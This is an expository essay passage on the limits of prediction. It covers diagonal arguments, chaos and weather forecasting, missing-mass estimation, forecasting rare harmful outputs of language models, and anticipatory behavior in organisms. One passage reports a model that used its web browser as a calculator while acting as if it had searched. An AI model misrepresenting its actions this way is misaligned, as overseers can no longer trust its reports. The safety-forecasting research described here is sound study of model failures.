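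The resulting sequence may be very simple. For example, one predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It begins with 0, so the recipe gives 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the recipe gives 0. The digits are now tied, so it guesses 0, and the recipe gives 1. The sequence continues as 101010 and so on, and this predictor gets every digit wrong, even though a small child would soon learn the pattern.

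A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last digit easily predicts 101010. The recipe defeats it with 111111, which the majority predictor learns after one mistake. The two predictors have different blind spots even when given the same record, so experience alone does not determine what an agent can foresee. This matters for the 2013 paper's remark about known intelligences, because two agents can live through identical events and expect different things next, even if each has some blind spot.

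An agent could learn both sequences by running both predictors and following whichever has done better lately. But the combination is also a predictor, so the same recipe produces a somewhat more complicated sequence that it cannot learn.

### The price of a stronger predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. He measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, even if nobody knows when it has stopped.

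Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses Putnam's recipe, which defeats a predictor with a sequence that reverses each of its guesses. Generating that sequence takes only the predictor's program and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. But if the predictor learns everything up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much below n. This limit holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, time and memory.

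Predictors that strong do exist. For n = 1,000, Legg describes one that is about 1,021 bits long, plus a constant. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and bases its predictions on one whose output matches the record. To determine when it has waited long enough, it must be given the number of those programs that go on producing output forever. No general procedure can calculate this number. Legg writes that the extra length of a strong predictor must be special information that "cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence".

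In the terms used earlier, that information has to be inherited. There must be some fairly simple patterns that an architecture such as AERA, which starts from a small seed, will never learn, no matter how long it runs or how much data it receives. A small predictor can't do well on all sequences up to a high level of complexity, but it may do well on particular complex ones. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 succeeds on a string of a million random digits followed by endless 0s.

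The sequences in these proofs are tailored to the predictor. An agent would meet one outside mathematics only if it faced a process that works out what the agent expects and then does something else. Opponents do this, unlike storms and bridges, and an opponent with a copy of the agent's software can follow Putnam's procedure exactly. Legg notes that reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so the opponent needs hardly more computing power than the agent.

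The pattern in these events is arguably of an unknown kind, though the individual digits are not. Each digit is a 0 or a 1, and the predictor can represent both. But the majority predictor cannot represent "alternating", no matter how many times it fails. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor has some pattern that it cannot represent.

### Is almost universal good enough?

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach can reply that it describes an ideal that real systems approximate. Sterkenburg examines several fallback versions of this reply and finds that each one fails.

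The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin had recast the method by relaxing the demand for computability. In his version, a program approximates each underlying probability from below, getting closer the longer it runs. This class of hypotheses includes a universal member, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply to the probabilities of whole records. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, which is harder to approximate. The approximations eventually converge to the right value, but the user can never tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a forecast by tomorrow has to stop the calculation at some point. If a rule decides when to stop, the method plus the rule is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

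Advising researchers to get as close as they can to Solomonoff's ideal doesn't help much either. Sterkenburg argues that any working prediction method counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable choice of language and time limit. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and that designers would do better to think hard about the assumptions built into the methods they have. He seems right that no method can be universal, but methods could still work over a very wide range of realistic situations, and Solomonoff's bound fairly describes what one would want from them.

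The conflict becomes sharper when the agent can state hypotheses in a richer language. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study systems that assign probabilities to sentences in a language containing arithmetic, which scientific hypotheses usually require. In the standard system, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula that defined the probabilities would therefore also define the truths of arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. So nobody can define the probabilities in that language, let alone compute them. Mercier and colleagues then weaken the system by tying the probabilities to what one can prove instead of what is true. The probabilities can then be defined, but no computer can calculate them.

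### How far ahead can anyone forecast chaos?

Even an agent that knows the exact laws of its world may be unable to foresee much, because it has to measure the present state and every measurement has some error.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If the error is e₀ at the start and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance E. Setting e(t) equal to E and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

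T = d × log₂(E/e₀)

If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.25 °C that doubles every two days, and the largest acceptable error is 4 °C, the error can double four times, so the horizon is 8 days. Making the measurements ten times more accurate multiplies E/e₀ by ten and extends the horizon by d × log₂10, which is about 3.3 doubling times, or 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. A forecast for day 100 would need an initial error below four millionths of a billionth of a degree.

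Each extra week of forecasting requires accuracy to improve by the same factor, so the required accuracy soon becomes absurdly high. But in this simple model, a sufficiently accurate forecaster could predict any day, however distant.

Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who made the butterfly effect famous, argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is even harder to predict than this. Air moves on many scales, from gusts to continent-sized waves, and forecast errors grow faster at small scales and then spread to larger ones. Suppose errors take 10 days to spread to the largest systems from the next size down, 5 days to reach that size from the one below, 2.5 days for the step before that, and so on. However small the scale at which the first error appears, it reaches the largest systems within 20 days. Better instruments can therefore extend the forecast toward 20 days but not beyond. Using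 numbers meant to resemble the real atmosphere, Lorenz found that single cumulus clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz estimated "perhaps three weeks" and warned that his figure rested on assumptions he could not rigorously defend. Shen and colleagues regard the two-week limit as an empirical rule, comparable to Moore's law in computing, and not as fundamental physics.

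### A test with a machine-learning model

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of weather data to make forecasts. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, traced the error back through the network to the starting state, changed that state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

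The average error ten days ahead fell by 86 percent, and the least successful case improved by 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, the starting state was tuned against 32 days of subsequent weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill to day 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as ordinary measurement errors.

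No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, not that anyone knows how to find them in advance. They infer that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month, and that errors in small motions may disturb it less than Lorenz thought.

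One reason to doubt the inference is that tuning may correct GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, so much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast. They accept that the tuned states contain some information specific to that model, but point out that Pangu-Weather could use only part of each one, since it starts from a single moment and GraphCast starts from two. They also note that the average change makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air in the tropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that part of this flow was too weak in the original starting states. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from better starting states.

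A more serious doubt is whether a model like GraphCast has a butterfly effect at all. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, and tiny errors did not suddenly grow. Networks given the full data behaved much more like the real system, in which tiny errors do grow suddenly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. The version with one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days.

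Vonich and Hakim also tested a network trained to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather, and it succeeded for 6.5 days back. This should be practically impossible, since friction and mixing destroy the information. The networks manage it because their training data leave out fast, small motions, so they learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one. A month of skill in such a model is therefore weak evidence about how long the real atmosphere stays predictable. It is still some evidence, because Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against real weather rather than another run of the model. The intrinsic limit for large weather patterns is less certain than textbooks suggest, but the limit for a forecaster who doesn't yet have next month's data has hardly changed.

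Chaos limits predictions of timing. Forecasters know what storms are and roughly how many to expect in a season, but they cannot say whether one will arrive on a given afternoon six weeks from now. This limit does little harm to preparation, since a town can size its storm drains without knowing the date. How well weather models predict storms stronger than any in their training data is a separate question from chaos.

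### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the course of history was unpredictable for logical reasons. He directed the argument at Marx and others who claimed to have found laws of history. If knowledge really grows, he reasoned, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", so nobody can predict by scientific methods how it will grow. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, nobody can predict the course of history either.

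McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the farming methods and population trends of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. McDonough also says that Popper found the premise about knowledge convincing in itself but admitted that this did not prove it.

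Nobody can state the full content of a discovery before anyone has made it, because stating it would be making it. But the premise that future knowledge can't be predicted is too strong as stated. A mathematician who starts a week-long calculation on Monday can predict that she will know the answer next Monday, though not what it will be. A chemistry teacher can predict in detail what the students will discover this afternoon, because the teacher already knows it. And a manufacturer may reasonably expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing which invention will make them so.

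The weaker premise implies only that no one can predict the parts of history that depend on the content of new ideas. It does not rule out predicting eclipses or next year's school enrollment. Popper accepted some of this, since he allowed that economists can predict what will follow under specified conditions. Malthus could have made his forecast less definite to allow for unspecified improvements in farming. His uncertainty would have been justified, but he would have known no more about fertilizer.

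Of the arguments here, Popper's comes closest to covering events of an unknown kind. A doctor in 1800 had no concept of an antibiotic, let alone a date for its arrival, and more case notes of the usual sort would not have supplied the concept. Someone would have had to invent it, and inventing it would have been a large part of the discovery.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

McDonough adds that by publishing a theory of how capitalism would collapse, Marx told capitalists what to fix, which made the collapse less likely.

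An agent that acts among other agents usually can't ignore this effect, though a forecaster who studies the stars can. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) develops the point into a general theory. It treats observing, predicting and remembering as things that physical devices do, and its results follow from the fact that each device is part of the universe it makes inferences about.

In the basic case, a machine answers questions with a lamp that shows green for "yes" and red for "no". If we ask whether the lamp will show red when it answers, both possible answers are false, because green means that the lamp will be red and red means that it won't. More memory or complete knowledge of physics would not help. The argument has the same structure as Putnam's recipe, except that here the machine's own answer does the reversing.

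Wolpert also defines "strong inference" as, roughly, one device's ability to work out what another would conclude for any question put to it. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other. Similarly, suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. If each could work out the other's choice in time to respond, the coins would have to match and differ at once, so at most one of them can have that ability. Trading programs in a market that try to predict one another are in much the same situation.

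These theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are, which makes them unusually secure but also rather limited. They guarantee that every device gets some question wrong, but that question is about the device itself or a rival of equal power. A weather service, for example, loses nothing if it cannot predict the color of its own lamp. The questions also concern known kinds of events, since the machine can already represent both red and green.

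Wolpert also extends the framework to devices that control things and derives similar impossibility results, so there are outcomes that a given controller cannot guarantee. This limits what an agent with rivals can avoid. Even if Bob knows exactly what a match is and has seen a thousand of them, he cannot be sure of avoiding one against an Ann who can predict his choices, though he can still decide beforehand how much to bet.

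## Can an agent estimate how much it has not yet seen?

How much Bob should bet depends on how often he expects to lose, and he can estimate that from past rounds. An agent worried about events of an unknown kind has no past cases to count, but it can sometimes estimate how likely a surprise is without knowing what the surprise will be.

### A record without failures

Suppose a delivery drone has made 300 flights without crashing. If every flight has the same chance p of a crash, and one flight doesn't affect another, the chance of 300 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A large p would make that record very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would give the record less than a 5 percent chance, so for n flights the highest p they accept satisfies

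(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 1 percent for the drone's 300 flights. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To be 95 percent confident that the drone crashes less than once in a million flights, its owners would need three million flights without a crash.

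The rule of three can mislead when the chance of failure changes over time, as it did for the bridge that carried a billion trucks and then collapsed under the next one. The billion safe crossings implied a failure rate below three in a billion, but only on the assumption that every crossing carried the same risk.

Ruling out new kinds of failure takes more data than the rule of three suggests, because an auditor may overlook a single odd case and because there may be several new kinds, any of which could be missed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI accounted for both problems. They audited about 700,000 responses that GPT-5.4 had given to real users, looking for kinds of misbehavior not yet on their list. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would catch any that occurred at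 least ten times in the sample. A kind that makes up one in 35,000 responses should occur about 20 times in the sample, and has only a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent. The audit found nothing new, so under these assumptions they could be 95 percent confident that no new kind was as common as one in 35,000 responses. The rule of three alone would have given a limit of one in 233,000.

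The assumption that the audit catches everything that appears ten times is hard to check. The evidence for it is a single behavior, "calculator hacking", in which the earlier model GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release. But a known kind of failure can still be far more common than expected. They later forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2.

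### Counting the kinds that appeared once

Most records contain many kinds of event, some common and some that turned up only once. While breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found that the kinds that turned up once carry information about the kinds that haven't turned up at all. Their estimate concerns the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds not yet observed:

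missing mass ≈ (number of kinds observed exactly once) / n

Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 40 of the species in the collection have only one specimen. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 40/1,000, or 4 percent.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. Suppose the naturalist takes one butterfly out of the collection and treats it as the next catch. It would count as a new species only if none of the other 999 butterflies belongs to its species. Repeating this for every butterfly gives 40 new species in 1,000 tries. This is a decent estimate of the chance that the real next catch will be a new species, as long as the butterflies arrive independently from the same population. The naturalist still can't predict what a new species will look like.

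The estimate covers only the next catch, or the next few. Alexander Steven Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years around 1940, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and Toulmin later showed that the answer is approximately the alternating sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to about 75. For a period t times as long as the first, the sum becomes 118t − 74t² + 44t³ − …. With t = 5, for ten more years of trapping, the fifteenth term alone is about 183 billion species. In 2016, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu extended the usable range to new samples roughly log n times as large as the original, where n is the original sample size, and proved that no method can do much better.

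### When the count misleads

An agent's experience usually comes as one continuous stream in which each moment resembles the one before, rather than as independent samples. Pananjady and colleagues show that this can badly distort the estimate of missing mass. In a version of their example, a robot takes 1,000 photographs in a building with a million rooms. Before each photograph it has a 1 percent chance of moving to a random room; otherwise it stays put. It will see about ten rooms, so it will have missed more than 99.99 percent of the building. But it will have taken about a hundred photographs of each of them, so hardly any room will appear only once, and the estimated missing mass will be at most 1 percent.

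Their remedy is to leave out the photographs taken shortly before and after each one as well, then check whether the same room appears anywhere else in the record. This works if the omitted stretch is longer than the time it takes for the robot's location to become nearly independent of where it was before. The error then depends on the length of the record divided by that time, so 1,000 photographs may be only as informative as about ten independent ones.

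The estimate also depends on how the agent sorts its observations. If the naturalist treats every butterfly as unique, all 1,000 kinds appear once and the estimated missing mass is 100 percent. If "butterfly" is the only category, the estimate is zero. In Rovatsos's model of the hotel safe, the estimate is zero once every combination of state and input has occurred a few times, although a thief can still carry the safe away. The estimate covers only some events of an unknown kind, because it accounts for new values of the variables the agent records but not for variables it doesn't record.

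For rare dangers, the relative error of an estimate can matter more than the absolute error. If the true missing mass is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the difference is tiny, but the estimate is a thousand times too high. That might matter to the operator of a nuclear plant, though not to a naturalist. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that this relative error may fail to shrink however much data the agent collects. It does shrink for certain sources with a heavy tail, meaning many rare kinds whose combined probability is substantial. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator can avoid the problem for every source. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the agent needs some assumption about the world that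 it can't get from its record.

### Sizes beyond the record

The formula uses only counts, so it can give a 4 percent chance of a new species but can't estimate how likely that species is to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. An agent's own record is also biased toward mild surprises, because the agent doesn't survive to record a surprise that destroys it.

For events that differ in size, such as floods, statisticians use extreme value theory. Engineers have to use perhaps a century of measurements to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. The theory helps because, for a very wide range of data sources, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of only three families of curves.

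Suppose a river rises above 3 meters once in 10 years on average, and above 4 meters once in 100 years. If flood heights have an exponential tail, each further meter makes a flood ten times rarer, so the river should pass 6 meters once in 10,000 years. If the tail follows a power law, the same two figures imply a 6-meter flood about once in 2,600 years. If the valley widens at 5 meters so that the water can't rise further, a 6-meter flood will never happen. The few large floods on record often fit more than one family of curves, and a town that chooses the wrong one may badly misjudge how high to build its wall.

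This is still extrapolation about a known kind of event. The town's record covers floods caused by rain, and a flood from a dam bursting upstream would not follow the same curve.

### Forecasting the failures of language models

Companies that release language models can test a model on thousands or millions of inputs, but users may send it billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that at that scale, behavior too rare to observe in testing will happen fairly regularly.

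A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. So each request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refused it every time in a short test.

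Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred. They measured the probability for each test request and looked at how the highest one grew as they added requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assumed that

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that they fitted to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developers could foresee a serious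 failure even though every request in their test was practically harmless.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

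The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that errors of this size made little practical difference, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were far off.

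The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users adapt to the model or put it to new uses. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail even when the source stays the same. If one dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the line fitted to the test describes only the other kinds, and the forecast is too low. Using real user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which were of very different sizes.

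Schwarzer and Niekum reason that if a model's behavior on common requests carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecasting formula can predict the second from the first. They changed the model instead, training it so that its worst failures lie closer to the line extrapolated from its milder ones. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training, which changed the model as little as possible, improved the forecast about threefold on the toxic messages. But the training needs examples of the rare kinds of request, so someone must already have come across them.

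### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers could also run a system, wait for it to fail and fix whatever went wrong. Whether this ever makes the system safe depends on how surprises are distributed. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two self-driving cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drive a billion test miles.

Suppose two self-driving cars each meet a surprise about once per million miles, and engineers test each car for a billion miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. The engineers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The engineers see and fix about 1,000 of them, but 99,000 remain, so the car now goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million.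 In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that such a heavy tail of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing.

Good and Turing's method can distinguish these two cars. Both test logs contain about 1,000 surprises. In the first log, practically no kind appears only once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a kind already seen. In the second, about 990 kinds appear once, so the next surprise has a 99 percent chance of being of a new kind. The engineers can learn from the second log that their repairs are nearly useless, without knowing anything about the 99,000 surprises still to come.

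Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and on one slide he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Still, there is some reason to expect a heavy tail on real roads. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that many surprises are ordinary things in an unusual combination. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A thousand familiar objects make about half a million pairs, and a car can't practice with every pair.

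The arithmetic assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each also removed 49 related ones, the 1,000 repairs would cover half of the 100,000 kinds, and the car would go two million miles between surprises. So a heavy tail limits developers much less when their fixes generalize. Koopman also doubts that they will, noting that retraining a car on a known problem sometimes fails to fix even that problem. He thinks there are too many rare cases for developers to catch them all, and that robotaxi companies have in effect admitted this by having people assist the cars remotely.

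### Reasoning about what one is unaware of

The naturalist can assign a probability to finding some new species, but that possibility is surprisingly hard to fit into the usual theory of rational choice.

The standard theory describes uncertainty with a set of possible states of the world. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state that the person considers possible. In 1998, the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that such a model cannot represent unawareness. A roulette player who has never thought of the pocket 00 doesn't know about it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. He can't know that he is unaware of 00, because he would need to have 00 in mind to know it. For the same reason, he is unaware of his own unawareness of it.

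These assumptions lead to a contradiction, even though they seem harmless. The player can never know that he is unaware of 00, so the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of 00" is true in every state. In the standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so he knows this statement. But he is also unaware of his unawareness of 00, and under the assumptions, someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The contradiction disappears only if the player was aware of 00 all along.

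Later models, such as the one Heifetz, Meier and Schipper published in 2006, solve this by giving the player a smaller set of states that leaves out 00. An economist who knows about 00 can then describe a player who doesn't, but the model doesn't help the player himself.

The player can still think "this wheel may have a pocket I haven't thought of", even though he can't think "I am unaware of 00". The Australian economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that experience can support this kind of thought, although logic alone cannot. The player may remember earlier games when something happened that he had never considered. He may also notice that other players overlook possibilities that are obvious to him, and infer that he is probably overlooking some too. This is ordinary induction, with the weaknesses that Hume described, but it lets an agent learn from experience about the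 limits of that experience.

Philosophers of science use the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the claim that none of the explanations anyone has thought of is true. In 1970, Abner Shimony recommended including one among the hypotheses under consideration, because scientists who divide all their confidence among existing theories leave none for a theory nobody has invented yet.

The catch-all is hard to use because no definite predictions follow from it. A doctor considering flu, malaria and "something else" can say how likely a rash is with flu or malaria, but not with "something else", because that depends on what the other illness is. The doctor can therefore use the rash to compare flu with malaria, but can't calculate how much it should raise or lower the probability of the catch-all.

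In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, "reverse Bayesianism", for updating probabilities when somebody does think of the missing possibility. The rule is to shift some probability to it from the old possibilities, keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. The roulette player began by giving each of the 37 pockets a probability of 1/37. After he learns of 00, those pockets must remain equally likely, so if he gives 00 a probability of 1/38, each of the others also gets 1/38. The rule doesn't determine how much probability he should give 00.

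The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change the ratios. In one of their examples, a man's partner claims to be working late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests a possibility he hadn't considered, that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He should now think it more likely than before that they are just good friends, relative to an affair, because good friends might plan a party together. The objection seems right. The rule is reasonable for the roulette wheel because 00 doesn't affect whether 7 is likelier than 12, but many real discoveries do affect how likely older ideas are relative to each other.

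Steele and Stefánsson think an agent should reason in advance about how its awareness might grow. If similar situations give it reason to expect that new possibilities will change its opinions in a certain direction, it should take account of this now. A builder who has found an unforeseen expense in every renovation should raise today's estimate, even if she can't name the expense. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the next renovation being like the earlier ones, just as the naturalist relies on the next butterfly coming from the same population.

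Counting can also help set the probability of the catch-all. If every new idea takes its probability from the catch-all and nothing replenishes it, the catch-all shrinks with each surprise. That seems backward, since a run of surprises is a reason to expect more. The Good–Turing estimate rises after a surprise instead. If the naturalist's next butterfly is a new species, the estimated missing mass goes up from 4 percent to 41/1,001, or about 4.1 percent. If it is a second specimen of a species caught once before, the estimate goes down to about 3.9 percent. The method suits butterflies better than scientific theories, because nobody draws theories at random from a population.

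### Acting on a surprise of unknown value

To choose between two actions, an agent needs to know how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how likely. Suppose a familiar route is worth 9 to a delivery robot and carries a 0.1 percent chance of an event of an unknown kind. A new route is worth 10 and carries a 4 percent chance. If u is the average value of an unknown event, the new route is better when

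0.96 × 10 + 0.04u > 0.999 × 9 + 0.001u

which works out to u > −15.6. The robot doesn't need the exact value of u. It only has to judge whether surprises are, on average, worse than −15.6. If both routes carried the same chance of a surprise, and surprises were equally bad on both, u would cancel out and the robot could ignore it.

Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to people who know they may be unaware of something. In the extended theory, a person assigns a value to outcomes nobody can yet describe, and an observer could infer that value from the person's choices. The value is low for a fearful person and high for an adventurous one. The theory describes how people choose, but it doesn't specify how fearful the robot should be.

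The robot could set u to the average value of its past surprises, but that average can be far too optimistic if very bad surprises are rare. If it has had 40 surprises, each with a value of about −1, it would set u at −1 and take the new route. But suppose one surprise in a thousand has a value of −100,000. The true average is then about −101, and the robot should have stayed on the familiar route. There is a 96 percent chance that none of its 40 surprises was of this kind, so its record would probably look the same as if such surprises didn't exist.

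The robot doesn't need a good estimate of u if something limits its losses. If its owner can guarantee that it will never lose more than 10 to a surprise, for example by sending it out with cheap parcels, then u can't be lower than −10, and the new route is better whatever the surprise is. Bob can limit his losses in the same way through the size of his stake, since if he bets ten dollars, he can't lose more than that, however well Ann predicts him.

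## Does any known intelligence foresee more than its experience allows?

Helgason and colleagues remarked that every known intelligence shares their agent's limit, but they offered no evidence. There is now a fair amount of evidence from cells, animals, human forecasters and language models. The simplest case is the bacterium E. coli, which can divide every twenty minutes in good conditions and so has almost no past of its own to learn from.

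### Bacteria that act early

E. coli lives in water, soil and the guts of mammals. *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behavior, describes what happens when a mammal swallows it. The cell warms to 37 °C as soon as it enters the mouth, but loses its oxygen only later, in the gut. A cell that merely reacted would keep its machinery for using oxygen running until the oxygen was gone.

In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie tested whether E. coli waits for oxygen to run low before adjusting to it. When they warmed some cells while keeping oxygen plentiful, the genes for using oxygen became less active, much as they do when oxygen runs low. They then grew the bacteria in a laboratory where warmth came with more oxygen instead of less. Within about a hundred generations, the descendants had largely lost the link between warmth and low oxygen.

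In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar response to sugars in E. coli. In the gut, the bacteria meet lactose first and maltose later. Cells given lactose also switched on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for lactose. This one-way response suggests anticipation, because accidental cross-talk between two similar systems could easily run in both directions. Strains that had lived on lactose for about 500 generations without maltose following it no longer switched on the maltose genes early.

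Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, extended the test to seven foods that occur in different parts of the intestine. Gene activity matched the expected pattern in 67 percent of cases, so the order of the foods seems to explain only part of how the cell regulates its genes. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, note that such behavior can look senseless at the time, as when a microbe increases its iron uptake even though iron is abundant.

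A cell can prepare for low oxygen in a gut without ever having been in one. A chemical pathway connects warmth to certain genes, and the cell inherited this pathway from ancestors that left more offspring because they had it. If anticipation requires representing the coming event, it is debatable whether the cell anticipates anything, because people can disagree about whether the pathway represents low oxygen.

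The broken sequence shows the limit of this kind of foresight. The first cells in the reversed environment still wrongly prepared for low oxygen and had no way of knowing better. The population corrected the mistake only because cells with the old wiring left fewer descendants. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, used a mathematical model to show that a slightly extended version of a common chemical circuit could let a single cell learn how its surroundings fluctuate. That would be operational experience in a bacterium, though the model shows only that it is possible.

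### Fears that nobody taught

The turquoise-browed motmot is a Central American bird that eats small reptiles and shares its range with venomous coral snakes. In 1975, the biologist Susan Smith reported that she had raised motmots by hand and offered them painted wooden rods. The birds pecked at rods with green and blue rings, and at rods with yellow and red stripes running lengthwise. They kept away from rods with yellow and red rings, a pattern like a coral snake's, and some gave alarm calls.

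These motmots had never seen a snake, so they could not have learned from their own experience that the pattern was dangerous. A motmot could hardly learn this by trial and error anyway, since the first bite might kill it. This sort of counterexample is a problem for the narrow reading of the 2013 claim.

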